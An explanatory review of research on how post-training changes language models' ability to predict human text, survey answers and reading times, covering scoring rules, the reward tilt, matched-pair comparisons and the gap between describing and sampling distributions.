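# Post-trained language models as degraded predictors of human text and behavior

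## Base models, post-trained models and how a prediction is scored

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for everything that could come next. Developers first pretrain the network to continue passages from an enormous collection of human writing, which produces a base model. They then post-train the base model to follow instructions, give answers people rate highly and solve problems correctly. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are post-trained. Many papers call such models "aligned" or "instruction-tuned".

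Predicting human text is the goal only of pretraining. To continue a forum thread well, a base model has to reproduce the posters' mistakes and quarrels, but an assistant that did the same would be a bad product. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer may want the model to have information about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers.

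Social scientists now use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents and experimental participants, so it matters to them how well a model still predicts people once developers have trained it to answer them. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), most such studies use post-trained models, which are easier to get and to prompt.

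### Next-token prediction and log loss

A language model predicts tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities make up its predictive distribution. Training compares this distribution with the token the writer used and adjusts the network to make that token more probable. Most of the training text comes from the web. For example, web pages make up about 85% of Dolma, the three-trillion-token collection that the Allen Institute for AI published and used to train its first OLMo models.

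Log loss measures a prediction's error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives 0.69 nats and 0.01 gives 4.6, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Papers on text often report perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if there were ten equally likely tokens. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses perplexity to compare base models with their post-trained versions on ordinary documents.

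Log loss has a property that matters for everything that follows: a model gets the lowest expected loss by giving its honest probabilities. Suppose that 70% of people answer a question with A and 30% with B, and that a model gives A the probability q. Its expected loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where 0.7/q equals 0.3/(1 − q). A model that instead gives A a probability of 95% lowers its loss a little on the seven people in ten who choose A, but raises it far more on the other three.

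The same argument gives a reason to expect calibration, meaning that the probabilities a model states match how often things happen. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) consider a model that is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on that set. If the questions have two possible answers, the loss would fall from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question, a small reduction that requires no new knowledge. Pretraining should make such reductions, at least where the adjustment is easy to learn. In their experiments, base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's plots of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which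 show good calibration before reinforcement learning.

Calibration is a weak requirement on its own. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Log loss measures how well forecasts make that distinction as well as how calibrated they are.

### What each stage of post-training rewards

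Post-training usually has three stages, starting with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to predict the responses token by token. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes the recipe behind several OLMo models, says this stage uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. The model is therefore still trained to predict text, but the text is now a curated set of answers, often not written by people. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, a later model in the same family, this stage uses about 2.3 million worked solutions from two other language models, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

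Preference training comes next, and raises the probability of answers that people, or a model standing in for them, rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that fits their choices. The standard assumption is that a labeler prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). The language model then generates answers and learns to produce the ones that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or the generation step. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

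The last stage, usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trains the model on tasks that a program can check. A fixed rule replaces the reward model. For example, the rule may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or test whether a response follows a formatting instruction. A wrong answer receives no reward, even if it is the mistake most people make.

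Developers often depart from this order. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows the released checkpoints of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a further alignment stage. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe in which each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models skip the first two stages and apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model. "Post-trained" therefore covers training methods that reward quite different things, so a result about one may not hold for another.

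The term "base model" has also become less precise. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in a late phase of base training to prepare the model for post-training. Comparing such a base model with its post-trained version may miss part of the effect of assistant training, because some of that training has already happened.

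### The reward tilt

Preference training by RLHF does not simply chase the highest score. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is beta times the KL divergence, which is the average, over the new model's own answers, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one. The model that does best on this combined objective has a simple form:

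**new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / beta)**

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after the multiplication we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes this as exponentially tilting the base model by the reward, and we can call it a "reward tilt" for short. A small beta means a weak penalty and a strong tilt.

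The formula describes the target of training, but researchers dispute how close real training comes to it and whether the target has to be narrow. The starting model is usually the product of supervised fine-tuning, so the tilt applies on top of whatever that stage has changed. Some recipes have no penalty, so the formula does not describe them. Karouzos and colleagues note that the reinforcement-learning stage of Olmo 3 runs without one.

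Suppose the base model matches people exactly on the question with the 70/30 split, and the reward for A is higher than the reward for B by 2 beta. The tilt multiplies the odds of A by exp(2), or about 7.4, so odds of 7 to 3 become roughly 17 to 1. If B has the higher reward by the same amount, the tilt divides the odds of A by about 7.4, making B the more likely answer.

| Model | A | B | Entropy (nats) | Expected log loss (nats) | Total variation distance |
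|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, matches people | 70% | 30% | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Tilted toward A | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0.212 | 0.911 | 0.245 |
| Tilted toward B | 24% | 76% | 0.551 | 1.081 | 0.460 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. With two answers, it is the share of probability that has moved from one answer to the other, which is 24.5 points in the first case and 46 in the second.

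Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer, and with two answers it reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats at an even split. The entropy of the human answers is also the lowest average log loss a model can achieve on this question, 0.611 nats, without information about the individual respondent. A log loss therefore means little until it is compared with another model's loss on the same data. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) defines a model as calibrated when its own entropy equals its log loss. The base model in the example is calibrated in this sense. The model tilted toward A has an entropy of 0.212 nats and a loss of 0.911, so it is far too confident.

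The two tilts produce different kinds of error. A model tilted toward A is overconfident in the right answer. Its top choice is still the most common human answer, so its accuracy, which counts only correct top choices, does not change. This error is easily corrected with temperature, a setting that divides the logarithms of the probabilities before rescaling them. A temperature above 1 flattens a distribution, and one of about 3.4 would bring this one back to 70/30. A model tilted toward B puts the wrong answer first, which lowers its accuracy from 70% to 30%. No temperature can fix that, because flattening only moves the distribution toward an even split, where the loss would be 0.693 nats, still worse than the base model's. A researcher who finds that post-training has raised a model's log loss therefore needs a second measurement, such as accuracy, to know which error is responsible.

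The same error can also be small by total variation distance and large by log loss. A model that gives A 100% on this question is at a distance of only 0.3 from the human distribution, but its expected log loss is infinite, because three people in ten give an answer to which it assigned zero probability. Log loss has the practical advantage of needing only individual responses. Total variation distance needs the response distribution, the shares of a population that give each answer, so it suits surveys better than experiments in which every participant has a different history. Forecasting studies often use the Brier score or CRPS. As with log loss, forecasters get the best expected score on these by reporting the probabilities they believe.

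### Three ways to read a prediction

All of these scores require a distribution, and there are three common ways to get one from a language model.

The most direct way to get a prediction from a model is to read its token probabilities. The researcher stops the text exactly where the answer should begin and looks up the probability of each possible answer. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, do this with records of people playing bargaining games. Their prompt ends in a half-finished data field for the player's decision, and they divide the probabilities of "accept" and "reject" by the sum of the two. Binz and colleagues apply the method to whole transcripts of psychology experiments. In one experiment, participants see letter strings such as "bunkpunk" and press one key for an English word and another for anything else.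 Binz and colleagues score only the participants' responses, and if a response takes several tokens, they add up the log losses of those tokens.

This method is deterministic and needs only one pass through the model, but it can mislead in two ways. The model may put most of its probability on tokens that are not answers, in which case the division magnifies noise. Shapira and colleagues drop a pair of models if either gives the answer tokens less than 80% of the probability on average. A model may also favor an option because of its letter or its place in the list, regardless of its content.

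Sampling means having the model answer as a respondent many times and counting the answers, instead of reading the probabilities directly. When the answer is one token and the temperature is 1, this only estimates the token probabilities, with added noise. With 200 draws from a 70/30 distribution, the standard error is about three percentage points. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick "random" numbers, reads the entire distribution instead of drawing from it. Sampling is useful when the answer is free text, because many wordings can express the same opinion and no single token carries it. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues have models reply to survey questions as if in an interview, without seeing the answer options, and a second model sorts each reply into a category. This removes the bias toward certain letters or positions but introduces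 sorting errors. The second model's agreement with an expert was 0.66 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The third way is to have the model describe the distribution by asking it once what percentage of people would give each answer. This is a factual question about a population, the kind that post-training prepares a model to answer, and it involves no random choice.

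These readings can differ widely. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip. The token probabilities were far from the stated bias, but the results were much closer when the models wrote out thirty flips in a row or stated the percentages. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, but gave the correct percentages when asked to describe the distribution. On some tasks, the gap between the two leading answers was so wide that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature near 17, and the provider allows at most 2.

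In both experiments the prompt contained the correct distribution, so they test whether a model can act on a distribution, not whether it can predict what people do. But they make it hard to accept any unqualified claim that a model predicts people well or badly, because on the 70/30 task GPT-4o is either perfect or as wrong as a model that gives B zero probability, depending on how one asks.

### What a fair comparison needs

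To find the effect of post-training, researchers have to compare a base model with the post-trained model made from it. Such a matched pair shares its architecture and pretraining data. Two models from different companies differ in those as well, so any gap between them could come from those differences or from post-training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which tests whether post-training makes models invent more references, uses open-weight models for this reason. Base versions aren't available for models that companies offer only through an interface, so nobody can separate the effect of post-training on those models from other differences between them.

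Grief-Albert and colleagues could not say whether their findings hold for the strongest models, because developers do not release the base versions. Some open-weight models also lack a public base version, including Qwen 3 32B, a widely used Chinese model. Binz and colleagues found none for the larger models in the latest Qwen generations.

Comparing a matched pair of base and post-trained models does not show whether further training of any kind would have had the same effect. Jang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 with five tasks in which the model draws answers from a stated distribution. The average distance from the target distribution was 0.203 for the base model, 0.168 for a version trained on trillions more tokens without instruction tuning, and 0.540 for the instruction-tuned version. When a developer releases the checkpoint from every stage, researchers can also measure how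 the distance changes at each one. For OLMo 2, it rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Each stage starts from the one before, so these figures do not show what DPO or reinforcement learning would have done alone.

A comparison should also control for prompt format. Post-trained models usually receive their input in a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Base models have no such format and just continue a document. Grief-Albert and colleagues gave their base models an interview transcript to continue and their post-trained models an instruction to play a participant. This is sensible, but it means the two models in a pair differ in their prompts as well as their training. Giving both models the same prompt isn't neutral either, because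 the format will be unfamiliar to one of them.

The best available answer is to run the comparison in several prompt formats. Shapira and colleagues did so with 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, counting which model's probabilities correlated better with what human players then did. Base models won 9.7 times as often as post-trained models when each got its usual format, 5.0 times as often when both got plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both got the chat template. Some of the larger margin in the usual formats may well have come from the prompts. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models predicted participants worse with their chat template than without it, and so reported their main results without it. A study that tests post-trained models only with the template would overstate the harm from post-training.

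A bad prompt can also hurt base models' predictions. When Shapira and colleagues replaced the half-finished data field with a looser ending, the total probability base models assigned to valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%, and they had to exclude those prompts from the comparison. Someone who tried only such a prompt could easily have concluded that base models cannot predict the game.

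## The view that learning to act makes a model a worse predictor

One explanation for the harm, which Li and colleagues argued for in 2024, is that an assistant has to do something a predictor must avoid. If so, better training methods could reduce the harm but never remove it. They call a base model a "world model", meaning one that gives accurate probabilities for what comes next in any document. "World" here means the world of text, so a model that could state every fact in an encyclopedia but gave inaccurate probabilities for the next word of a forum post would be a bad world model. They call a post-trained assistant an "agent model", meaning one that writes text to reach a goal.

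### Why an agent would have to be predictable

The argument starts with why base models struggle to write long answers. A prompt almost never determines what kind of document should follow. A base model asked to explain gene editing may continue with a textbook passage, a muddled student essay or a list of exam questions, because any of these could follow such a request on the web. It also samples one token at a time, and a single odd token can change which kind of document it is continuing. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one error. Li and colleagues think the real rate is higher, because a base model conditions on its own mistakes and then tends to make more.

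An agent can avoid this by making its own future predictable. If the opening paragraph promises a comparison of costs, the model has to be able to count on getting there. Li and colleagues put the point in the language of reinforcement learning, where an action a in state s leads to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s, a), and each new state brings a reward R(s′). In simplified form, for any action,

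Σ P(s′|s, a) R(s′) ≤ max R(s′),

because an average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it. An agent that can choose its next state therefore does at least as well as one whose moves are partly random. When a language model writes, the randomness comes from its own sampling. Training for reward should then push it toward phrases from which it can reliably reach a good ending. A predictor has to do the reverse and spread its probability as widely as real writers differ. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed capacity must give up some of one ability to gain the other.

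But the inequality only covers text that the model writes itself. Because a network's predictions depend on context, they could be narrow in the assistant's turn and broad on a page of Wikipedia. The two goals conflict only if the network is too small to do both, or if training on one affects the other. Only the first would be a real trade-off. The second would be a side effect that a developer might reduce by, for example, mixing ordinary text into post-training. Li and colleagues therefore need to show that post-trained models predict text worse, that the loss is hard to undo, and that it comes from acting.

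### Perplexity on ordinary text

Li and colleagues compared Meta's Llama 2 and the Allen Institute's OLMo with three post-trained versions: Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 (also made from Llama 2) and an RLHF version of OLMo. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text. Three held typical pretraining material (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers). Two held BBC stories and papers published after the models were developed. One held instructions with responses, and the last three held conversations with assistants, including Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless preference-training collections. The post-trained models had consistently worse perplexity than their base models.

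*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023), a study of how people read, found the same on two other collections. Perplexity rose on both collections in all five matched pairs, three from Llama 2 and two from Falcon.

| Pair | Newspaper text, base → post-trained | Added loss (nats per word) | Stories, base → post-trained | Added loss (nats per word) |
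|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 76.4 → 153.5 | 0.70 | 45.2 → 63.7 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 75.3 → 123.4 | 0.49 | 41.6 → 56.1 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.3 → 112.1 | 0.36 | 37.6 → 52.1 | 0.32 |
| Falcon 7B | 97.9 → 131.5 | 0.30 | 49.6 → 63.0 | 0.24 |
| Falcon 40B | 77.7 → 92.5 | 0.17 | 41.5 → 47.3 | 0.13 |

These perplexities are high because they are per word and the models had only the earlier words of the same sentence as context. An added loss of 0.70 nats means the post-trained model typically gave the actual word half the probability the base model gave it.

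The agent argument does not easily explain the results for the Falcon models. According to Kuribayashi and colleagues, their post-training was supervised only, with no reward for reaching a goal, yet their perplexity also rose. Imitating a narrow set of answers seems to be enough to cause some of the decline in prediction. Reinforcement learning may well add to it. Perplexity rose more in Llama 2 than in Falcon, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the larger increases to reinforcement learning.

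If post-trained models predict worse because they lack the capacity for both abilities, larger models should lose less. In the table, Llama 2 fits this explanation on newspaper text, where the added loss falls by about half from the smallest model to the largest. On stories, the added loss hardly changes with size. The two Falcon pairs fit the explanation on both collections, but two sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

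Higher perplexity could just mean overconfidence, which a higher temperature would correct. Li and colleagues tested this with the Shannon game, which uses only the order of the model's probabilities. The model has to guess the last word of a narrative passage, and its score is the number of wrong guesses it ranks above the right one. After post-training, the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for Llama 2 7B and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70B model. Changing the temperature can't correct this, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The share of passages in which the first guess was right fell from 68.4% to 56.7% in the small model. In the large model it fell only from 67.6% to 66.5%, so most of the damage was further down its ranking.

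### Chat data and retraining

Li and colleagues accept that chat training can be expected to worsen perplexity on web text. They give more weight to the chat collections, where one might expect an assistant to do well. But the reward tilt moves a model toward highly rated replies, and an ordinary reply from such a collection may be far from those. The collections also contain users' messages, which assistants are not trained to predict. One would therefore expect poor perplexity on chat data even if the model did no planning.

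The retraining experiment is a better test. To find out whether the lost ability was still in the network but unused, Li and colleagues continued ordinary next-token training for both the base and the post-trained models, using the training portions of the same text collections. The base models still predicted text better, even on chat data.

How much this proves depends on how long the retraining lasted, but Li and colleagues don't report the number of steps or tokens, or the learning rate. If both models improve at a similar pace, the one that starts behind will stay behind for a while, even if it would eventually catch up. A plot of the gap against the amount of retraining would show whether the gap was levelling off or still closing. Li and colleagues conclude only that recovering the ability is at least not trivial, and say that a full answer is beyond the scope of their paper.

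The experiment also lacks a control for ordinary forgetting. Neural networks tend to lose some of what they have learned when they are trained on different data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A researcher could train a base model on legal contracts for as long as post-training usually lasts, and then retrain it on web text in the same way. If that model also still predicted worse than the original base model, learning to act would explain little of the gap. Without this control, forgetting explains the result about as well as a conflict between acting and predicting does.

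### Anchor spans and signs of planning

Li and colleagues have more direct evidence that post-trained models predict their own text well. When a post-trained model continued its own text, its most probable token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models the figure was well below 0.7, whether the text was their own or a person's. A model's average log loss on text that it samples freely equals its entropy, so low perplexity on its own output means that its distribution is narrow. Li and colleagues therefore also adjusted the sampling of Llama 2 70B's post-trained version until its output was about as varied as the base model's, and the base model was still less confident.

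To find where the repetition occurs, Li and colleagues drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from base and post-trained models, then aligned the answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. Answers from the post-trained models shared long stretches of identical wording, in the same order, with more varied text in between. They call these stretches "anchor spans" and define them as passages of at least 30 characters that occur at the same aligned position in at least a fifth of the answers. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60% of a post-trained model's answers to a prompt. The base model's answers had no such structure in the examples they plotted, even though they had restricted its sampling to make overall variety similar. In the 7B models, for instance, 17.3% of two-token sequences were distinct in both sets of answers.

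Li and colleagues read the anchor spans as an implicit outline that lets the model plan ahead. They may simply be stock phrases that raters liked, since the overlap was greatest at the beginnings and ends of answers, where an assistant's habits are most uniform. The base models were also at a disadvantage, because a base model given a bare question may not answer it. Some of their variety probably comes from writing different kinds of document. One could test for planning by changing an anchor span halfway through an answer and checking whether the model adapts what follows.

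In the last experiment, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's internal activations, on layer 28 of the 32 layers in Llama 2 7B to predict tokens one to three positions beyond the next one. The probe was more accurate for the post-trained model on its own text than for the base model on its own text. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, later tokens are easier to predict in the post-trained model's text. They also found that the base model's activations predicted the post-trained model's text better than the post-trained model's activations predicted the base model's text, and suggest that the post-trained model contains a subset of the base model's knowledge. The difference in difficulty could explain this result as well.

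One of their measurements counts against the idea that narrowing causes the poor predictions. They counted the tokens in the vocabulary that received a probability above one in a hundred million. On its own text, the post-trained model put far fewer tokens above that threshold than the base model did, but on text by people it put slightly more. The count mainly reflects very unlikely tokens and is little guide to the leading ones, but it suggests that the narrowing depends on context. The network can apparently distinguish its own writing from people's to some degree, as it would need to in order to act and predict with the same weights. It still predicts people's text worse than the base model does, and results from the Shannon game suggest that this is partly because it ranks the candidates worse.

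Li and colleagues propose avoiding the conflict with a system that calls a world model when it needs a prediction and an agent model when it needs to act. Such a system would work whether or not one network could do both.

### Newer models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have changed their post-training a great deal since then. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B, a newer and much larger model. They measured style instead of likelihood. Each version had to continue a British English text from its first 500 words, and the researchers compared the continuation with the real one on six dimensions, such as how narrative or how informal the text was. They used the differences between the two halves of the human texts as a baseline.

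The Llama base model came closest to the human texts of all the models tested, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, and its average shift in style was about as large as the shift between the two halves of the human texts. The instruction-tuned version failed completely on some texts, giving them all much the same style regardless of the original. This agrees with Li and colleagues, but a model can match a writer's style and still predict the next word poorly. The instruction-tuned models also got different prompts, because they tended to summarize or grade the passage unless told to continue it. In Czech, the base models mostly failed to produce usable text, and Claude 3 Opus, a post-trained model, did best.

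*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests models' knowledge of the distributions of real populations, comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of models including Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 27B. All did poorly, but in every family the instruction-tuned version did at least as well as the base model. This is evidence against post-training causing a general loss of knowledge about the world, whatever its effect on next-word prediction.

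OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published loss figures, but these do not settle whether learning to act makes a model a worse predictor. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, released OpenAI's record in November 2026 and proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, describe the record as the log loss of 13 base models on unseen text from OpenAI's own codebase. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, followed with Anthropic's curve in December, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. Both records therefore leave out the models that people actually use. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's figure barely moved between GPT-4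 and GPT-5.2, and attributes most of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and reasoning. OpenAI's record cannot show how much predictive ability the models lost in that post-training.

Researchers could now measure this for open-weight models. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov computed perplexity on web text, code and other material too recent to be in any model's training data, but only for the base version of each model. Running Ivanov's public code on the post-trained versions as well would repeat Li and colleagues' first experiment on current models.

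### Human reading times

Training on human preferences might help a model predict what people expect as they read, even if it doesn't help the model predict what they write. Readers slow down at words they did not expect. Psycholinguists estimate how unexpected a word was by its surprisal, a language model's log loss on that word. Kuribayashi and colleagues predicted reading times from the length and frequency of each word, then added the model's surprisal and measured how much the fit improved.

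They conclude that instruction tuning often makes the fit worse, but their results depend on the measure. With surprisal, the post-trained model fitted better than its base model in eight of the ten comparisons within the Llama 2 and Falcon families. With two forms of entropy, which measure how uncertain the model was before it saw the word, the post-trained model fitted better in only seven of twenty.

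Even the improvements are less encouraging than they look, because models that predict text worse usually fit reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found this in 13 base models from two families. The larger models had lower perplexity and a worse fit, partly because they had memorized many names and so underestimated how long people spend reading them. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that the fit of most models peaks after about two billion tokens of training. The first LLaMA models were trained on at least a trillion. Most of the divergence from human readers thus happens during pretraining, before the model is trained to act.

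In 32 of 34 comparisons, including four with GPT-3.5 models, Kuribayashi and colleagues found that the post-trained model fitted reading times worse than a base model with the same perplexity would. The result held when the prompt told the post-trained models to predict the next word. Post-training raises perplexity, which should have improved the fit if it followed the pattern of higher perplexity going with a better fit. The errors that post-training adds are evidently different from those that human readers make.

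*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) also found no general improvement in predicting reading times. The study compared 17 instruction-tuned models with their 8 base models, using the reading times of 179 people on ten stories. In half of the cases, tuning left the correlation with reading times unchanged or lowered it. Only one of the tuned models had gone through RLHF, so the study mostly concerns supervised training. The researchers also used each model's internal activations to predict brain scans of people reading or listening to text, and tuning improved this match by 6.2% on average. Tuning therefore made the models' internal representations reliably more human-like, but not the output probabilities that the reading times test.

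## The view that the knowledge survives and only the answers narrow

Jang and colleagues offer a less pessimistic explanation than the conflict between acting and predicting. They think post-training leaves a model's information about a distribution largely intact, but that information no longer shapes its individual answers. They call this the "knows/does split". If they are right, researchers can still get good predictions from a post-trained model by asking it for percentages, and post-training harms only uses that need one answer at a time.

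### Drawing from a stated distribution

Much of Jang and colleagues' evidence comes from prompts like the 70/30 task, on which GPT-4o always answered A. When they swapped the two probabilities, it always answered B. The instruction clearly affected which answer GPT-4o gave, but it didn't make the answers vary. Another prompt asked for 1 half of the time, 5 the other half, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o avoided the forbidden numbers but answered 1 in all 200 calls.

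The same thing happened with random numbers. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o returned 42 in 78% of calls, and only 15 of the 100 numbers appeared. When the prompt ruled out 42, the model returned 37 in 52% of calls.

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 split and three distributions over the numbers 1 to 5. Eight of the prompts asked for a single draw. One of these gave GPT-4o a record of its own lopsided draws, another named the bias and told the model to counteract it, and a third supplied 20 example draws in the right proportions. None of the eight brought the average total variation distance below 0.43. Of the remaining two prompts, one asked for a list of 20 draws and the other for the percentages, and both reached 0.03. A perfect random sampler would also score about 0.03 on 200 flips of a fair coin.

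One of the failed prompts told the model to choose a number u between 0 and 1, then answer A if u was below 0.7 and B otherwise. On the 70/30 task, GPT-4o's answer matched its u on every call, but u always fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. The procedure had only moved the problem from choosing an answer to choosing u.

The list prompt works because the model seems to lay out a sequence with the right proportions, which is another way of describing the distribution, rather than draw each entry independently. Twenty independent coin flips would come out in a different order each time and usually miss an exact 10–10 split. GPT-4o's lists had nearly the same order in every call, and its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to one entry, the failure returned in full.

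Base models also sample poorly, but better than their post-trained versions. Jang and colleagues' gap in Qwen2.5 also appeared in Llama 3.1 and Mistral, where the average distance rose from about 0.2 in the base models to 0.34 and 0.45 after post-training. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same difference in token probabilities when they asked models for a random digit. Qwen3-8B assigned a 66% probability to one digit and 31% to another, while its base version assigned no more than 14% to any digit.

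Newer models differ considerably in how much their answers narrow. GPT-5.4 gave its favorite number, 73, in only 11% of calls and used 59 of the 100 numbers, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time. On the 70/30 task, GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer in 77% of calls, close to the target of 70%. But it still had a distance of 0.5 on a target with two peaks, so it was not a reliable sampler in general.

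### What temperature can repair

If the wrong answers were only a matter of overconfidence, a higher temperature should fix them. For the 70/30 task, Jang and colleagues measured a gap of 14.75 nats between the log-probabilities of A and B. The odds of A are therefore exp(14.75) to 1, or about 2.5 million to 1. A temperature T divides the gap by T, and a 70/30 split needs a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. The required temperature is

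T = 14.75 / 0.85 ≈ 17.

At the provider's maximum of 2, the gap is still 7.4 nats, and B would appear about once in 1,600 calls.

Even without that limit, a temperature of 17 would be useless for ordinary sampling, because it flattens probabilities across the whole vocabulary. A nonsense token 30 nats less likely than A would normally never appear, but at this temperature it would have about a sixth of A's probability, and a vocabulary may contain 100,000 such tokens. Gu and colleagues sampled at temperatures up to 10, and the models' answers still failed the statistical tests. The models also often stopped answering in the required form.

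A researcher who can read the token probabilities could discard everything except A and B before flattening. But the right temperature differs between targets, so choosing it requires already knowing the answer. By the same arithmetic, a 50/30/20 split on which GPT-4o had a gap of 3.75 nats needs a temperature of about 7, and a five-way split with a gap above 16 nats needs at least 56. No temperature works for the target that allows only 1 and 5, because any temperature high enough to equalize those two would also give probability to 2, 3 and 4.

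In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested a small version of Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), picking the best temperature for each target separately. This removed only 19% of the error. Many of the model's probabilities were wrong in a way that flattening cannot correct. For example, when told that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 68%.

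### Survey questions

Tests that leave the distribution out of the prompt are more relevant to predicting people. Meister and colleagues asked models to answer as members of a group, such as Democrats or the people of a given country, and compared their answers with the group's real ones. The questions came from American and international opinion surveys and a new survey about which books people would like to read. The table gives the average total variation distance for the three models whose token probabilities the researchers could read.

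| Model | Describing the distribution | Writing a list of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Token probabilities after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |

Giving every option the same probability would score 0.363. All three models beat that when they described the distribution but did worse when scored on their raw token probabilities. The smaller differences between describing and listing are harder to interpret, because even a perfect sampler would score 0.115 with only 30 draws.

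The results in the last column complicate the argument about temperature. Temperature scaling halved the error in GPT-4's probabilities on real surveys, so much of that error was overconfidence, but it hardly helped Llama 3 70B. The gaps of 14 nats or more come from prompts that state a target, and they may not be typical of ordinary survey questions.

Jang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with a five-point answer scale. They described 100 people by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and had GPT-4o answer each question once as each person. The resulting distributions differed from the real ones by an average distance of 0.46. When they instead asked the model once per question for the percentage of people giving each answer, without personas, the average distance fell to 0.22.

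The personas did not cause the difference. When Jang and colleagues replaced them with descriptions of people who had actually answered each question, the distance was 0.48. The advantage of describing was also not limited to familiar topics. On the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were worst, their distance was 0.34, against 0.49 for sampling.

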